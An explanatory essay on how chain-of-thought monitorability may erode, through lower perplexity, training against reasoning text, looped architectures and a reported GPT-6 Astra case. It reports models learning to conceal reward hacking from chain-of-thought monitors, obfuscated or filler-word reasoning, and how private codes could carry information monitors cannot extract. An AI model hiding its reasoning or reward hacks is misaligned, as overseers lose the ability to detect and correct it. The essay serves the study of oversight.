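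Developers train a language model first to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its success by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. If that probability rose to 1/5, its perplexity would fall to 5.

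Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable, so developers have worked for years to reduce perplexity. These models also seem to be able to do more without writing any chain of thought, which is called no-CoT capability. A likely reason is that human writing leaves out many intermediate steps. To predict the answer at the end of a textbook example that skips its working, a model has to work through the skipped steps in its activations.

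*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that lower perplexity and some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without a chain of thought. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, because a model that could skip or disguise its written reasoning may still write it out honestly. OpenAI still concludes from the two together that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

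*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a blog post by draganover (2026), gives further evidence for the link with perplexity. It measures no-CoT capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can do without visible reasoning, counted in the time a person would need. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary written by an AI, the post estimates a time horizon of 25 minutes for an OpenAI model, with a plausible range of 15 to 50. If the trend continues, the figure would reach an hour in 2027.

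A triage nurse usually needs only a few minutes per patient, so a 25-minute horizon on other kinds of task makes it quite likely, though not certain, that the model could triage patients without writing anything. If it could, the argument that a model must write out its intermediate results would no longer apply to triage. The model might still write readable reasons without needing to, but a hospital would then be relying on behaviour that a new version of the model might not have.

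### Training on the text itself

If developers penalise a model during training when its chain of thought reveals bad behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer mentioning what it does.

Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. When scoring took the chain of thought into account, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of hacking in the chain of thought fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the chain of thought was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that scoring the chain of thought caused the drop.

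Hiding the chain of thought from the scorer may not be enough to keep it transparent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training only on final answers can make it less so. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. And because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding such answers also rewards the reasoning behind them. The paper offers a remedy for each, so the problem may be manageable for developers who know to look for it.

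Developers also train on chains of thought by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the chains of thought of several models released in 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, although it aims not to. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure from such grading would damage monitorability. Anthropic has reported a similar accident.

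Training a model to leave a few topics out of its chain of thought may do only limited damage to monitorability. When Guan and colleagues rewarded one model for omitting three topics, including reward hacking, its monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because those topics rarely came up in training. They rewarded another model for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains became very short, and some contained only a filler word such as "Weasel".

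These results are a warning for anyone who wants to enforce visible reasoning. Suppose a regulator fines hospitals whenever a model's chain of thought shows it counting a psychiatric history against a patient, and the developer trains the model until such remarks disappear. The written reasoning would look better, but the history might influence as many decisions as before. The regulator would do better to penalise the influence itself, which it can measure by removing the history from old patient records, rerunning the model and checking whether its decisions change.

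### How a looped model works

An ordinary language model can return a result from layer 60 to layer 5 only by writing it down. A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, takes the output of a block of layers, which may be the whole stack, and runs it through the same block again. If the block includes both layers, layer 5 can use the result from layer 60 before the model has written anything.

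The extra passes use the same weights, so they add depth without making the model larger. If a model has some layers that run once and others that run T times for each token, its effective depth is:

effective depth = layers that run once + T × layers in the loop

For example, Ouro-2.6B, an open model from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs all of them four times, so its effective depth is 192. Developers who want more ability from a small, cheap model have a reason to use this method.

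Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether running more loops makes a model's written reasoning less informative. They gave two Ouro models questions that included either the right answer, presented as the user's guess, or another fact that affected the answer. In the harder tests, they also told the models not to mention this information. Under a direct instruction not to mention it, the smaller model's monitorability on logic fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. It also fell from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The models' success rate on the questions did not explain the change.

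On the other five kinds of task, including one on health, the number of loops made little consistent difference. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Loops can therefore make written reasoning less useful for monitoring, but they don't always. However, Wang and colleagues could test only small models, and eight loops is twice Ouro's default, so the results provide little evidence about a large commercial model designed around looping.

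### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Many safety researchers had feared a move towards "neuralese", their name for reasoning in a model's activations that people can't read. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Ryan Greenblatt had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that investigation had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. He said that if the report was true, the change "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

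Pachocki replied within hours. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence, but said the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He also said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability", in which other companies gave up readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI had.

The size of the increase in depth affects whether a model still has to write out its reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 10,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A model that can do 100 steps per token has to write at least 100 tokens to solve it. At twice the depth, it still has to write at least 50. If a developer raised the number of loops until the model could do 10,000 steps per token, it could solve the problem without writing out any reasoning. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much closer to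 an ordinary model than to that extreme. Several early critics softened their view after he gave the figure.

But a model can become harder to monitor without getting much deeper, as Astra did. OpenAI's system card, a document about the model's testing and risks, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. One reason is that Astra writes less. On some tests, Astra was about as easy to monitor as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was clearly harder to monitor on others, including one that involves diagnosing patients.

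Astra also has far more control over how it writes its chain of thought. OpenAI told several models how to write their reasoning. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In March, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Cheng reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has even more control than Astra, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

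The system card also has some reassuring results. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still worked well. When a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, a monitor that read everything could still find that reasoning. But OpenAI warns that if later models show a similar decline, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

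### Whether the new design was to blame

OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline to its greater intelligence, rather than to recurrent depth or training on the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, gave the same explanation. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) names three causes. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise, so the boundary between the two has blurred. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

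Some evidence suggests that this account is incomplete. If better pretraining were the whole explanation, Astra's no-CoT capability should lie near the trend for earlier models. According to Barlark, draganover found that Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above that trend on one benchmark, which is too far for ordinary scatter to explain. OpenAI's own chart shows Astra close to the trend line, but OpenAI included Astra when fitting the line. In its November study, OpenAI also accepts that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

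A jump above the trend shows that something other than perplexity changed, but the loops are only one possible cause. OpenAI could have changed its training data or methods at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, also warned that the model might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would inflate its score. Outsiders can't determine the cause because OpenAI doesn't let customers switch Astra's reasoning off completely.

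A decline caused by the loops would be less worrying, because developers could avoid it by not using them. If better pretraining is the cause, every developer that builds a more capable model in the usual way should expect the same decline.

### The worry about precedent

Some critics objected to recurrent depth even if its effect on Astra was small. Hashim reports that they saw any step that might weaken monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon". A rule against all such designs is simple, and a company can't break it gradually. Once a leading company uses two loops, it is harder to object to three, and each increase brings a commercial advantage. Greenblatt's biggest concern was that OpenAI or a rival would keep adding loops until a model did nearly all its reasoning in its activations.

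A small amount of looping has much the same effect as adding a few layers, which developers have always done to make models deeper and which nobody treated as unacceptable. But adding layers also makes a model larger and more expensive, which limits how many a developer will add. Loops remove part of that limit because they don't add weights, although each one takes time to compute.

Outsiders also had no way to check how far OpenAI had gone. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for details, the company referred it back to Pachocki's post. A hospital or regulator in the same position would have only one sentence from the developer to rely on. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki was among the researchers who had asked developers to report on monitorability a year earlier. In Europe, a code of practice for AI developers calls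 for such a report to the EU's AI Office, but a hospital would not necessarily see it.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

### Training models to be more informative

If training can make chains of thought less informative, it may also be able to make them more so. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output:

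mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the text

Suppose a triage model admits half of all patients. Before reading the model's reasoning, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the reasoning always lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, and those predictions are right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The reasoning therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the decision, while text unrelated to the decision would provide none.

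The method needs no monitor and no examples that people have labelled as good or bad, so it does not reward the model for leaving out what a monitor would flag, which was the problem with penalising bad thoughts. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models that had become less monitorable through compressed reasoning, training against a monitor, or training on specially written documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also made it easier to predict unsafe responses from the reasoning of models that had not been damaged in these ways.

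These results are encouraging, but in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A private code could carry a great deal of information that a monitor can't extract.

Mutual information also measures how well the text predicts the output, not whether it states the output's causes. If a model writes "his oxygen is normal, so he can go home" and then sends the man home, the text predicts the decision perfectly. The text would receive a high reward even if the model had based the decision on the man's psychiatric history. This kind of training could help someone who wants to catch a harmful action before it happens. It would be less useful to a patient who wants to know the real reason for a decision, unless developers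 also reward the model for mentioning facts that are known to have mattered. The training also would not make a model need its chain of thought, because a highly capable model could learn to write informative text and still be able to decide without it.

### Letting monitorability set the pace

Several people have proposed that developers advance only as fast as they can keep their models monitorable. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit. According to the summary of Pachocki's essay in Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but one company can't solve the problem alone. Pachocki wants governments to make safety standards a condition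 of further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

Regulators would need something to measure before they could set a limit. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how its models' no-CoT time horizons relate to their perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Emmons and colleagues designed their scores of legibility and coverage partly so that developers could track how each design decision affects the reasoning text. They warn that these scores describe a model's normal behaviour and can't replace tests of a model that is trying to hide something.

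If no-CoT capability rises whenever perplexity falls, developers could limit it only by giving up one of their main ways of improving models. Limiting perplexity alone would not be enough, because a new architecture can raise no-CoT capability by itself. Developers would also be tempted to exceed any limit that their competitors ignored, which is why Pachocki wants the limit to be mandatory.

The right limit also depends on what people want to protect. If models could do no more than an hour of human work without writing out their reasoning, investigators would probably still find readable plans after an attack that took days. The same limit would do nothing for decisions about triage, credit scoring or bail, which a person often makes in minutes. To cover those decisions, the limit would have to be lower than what the best models can probably already do without written reasoning.
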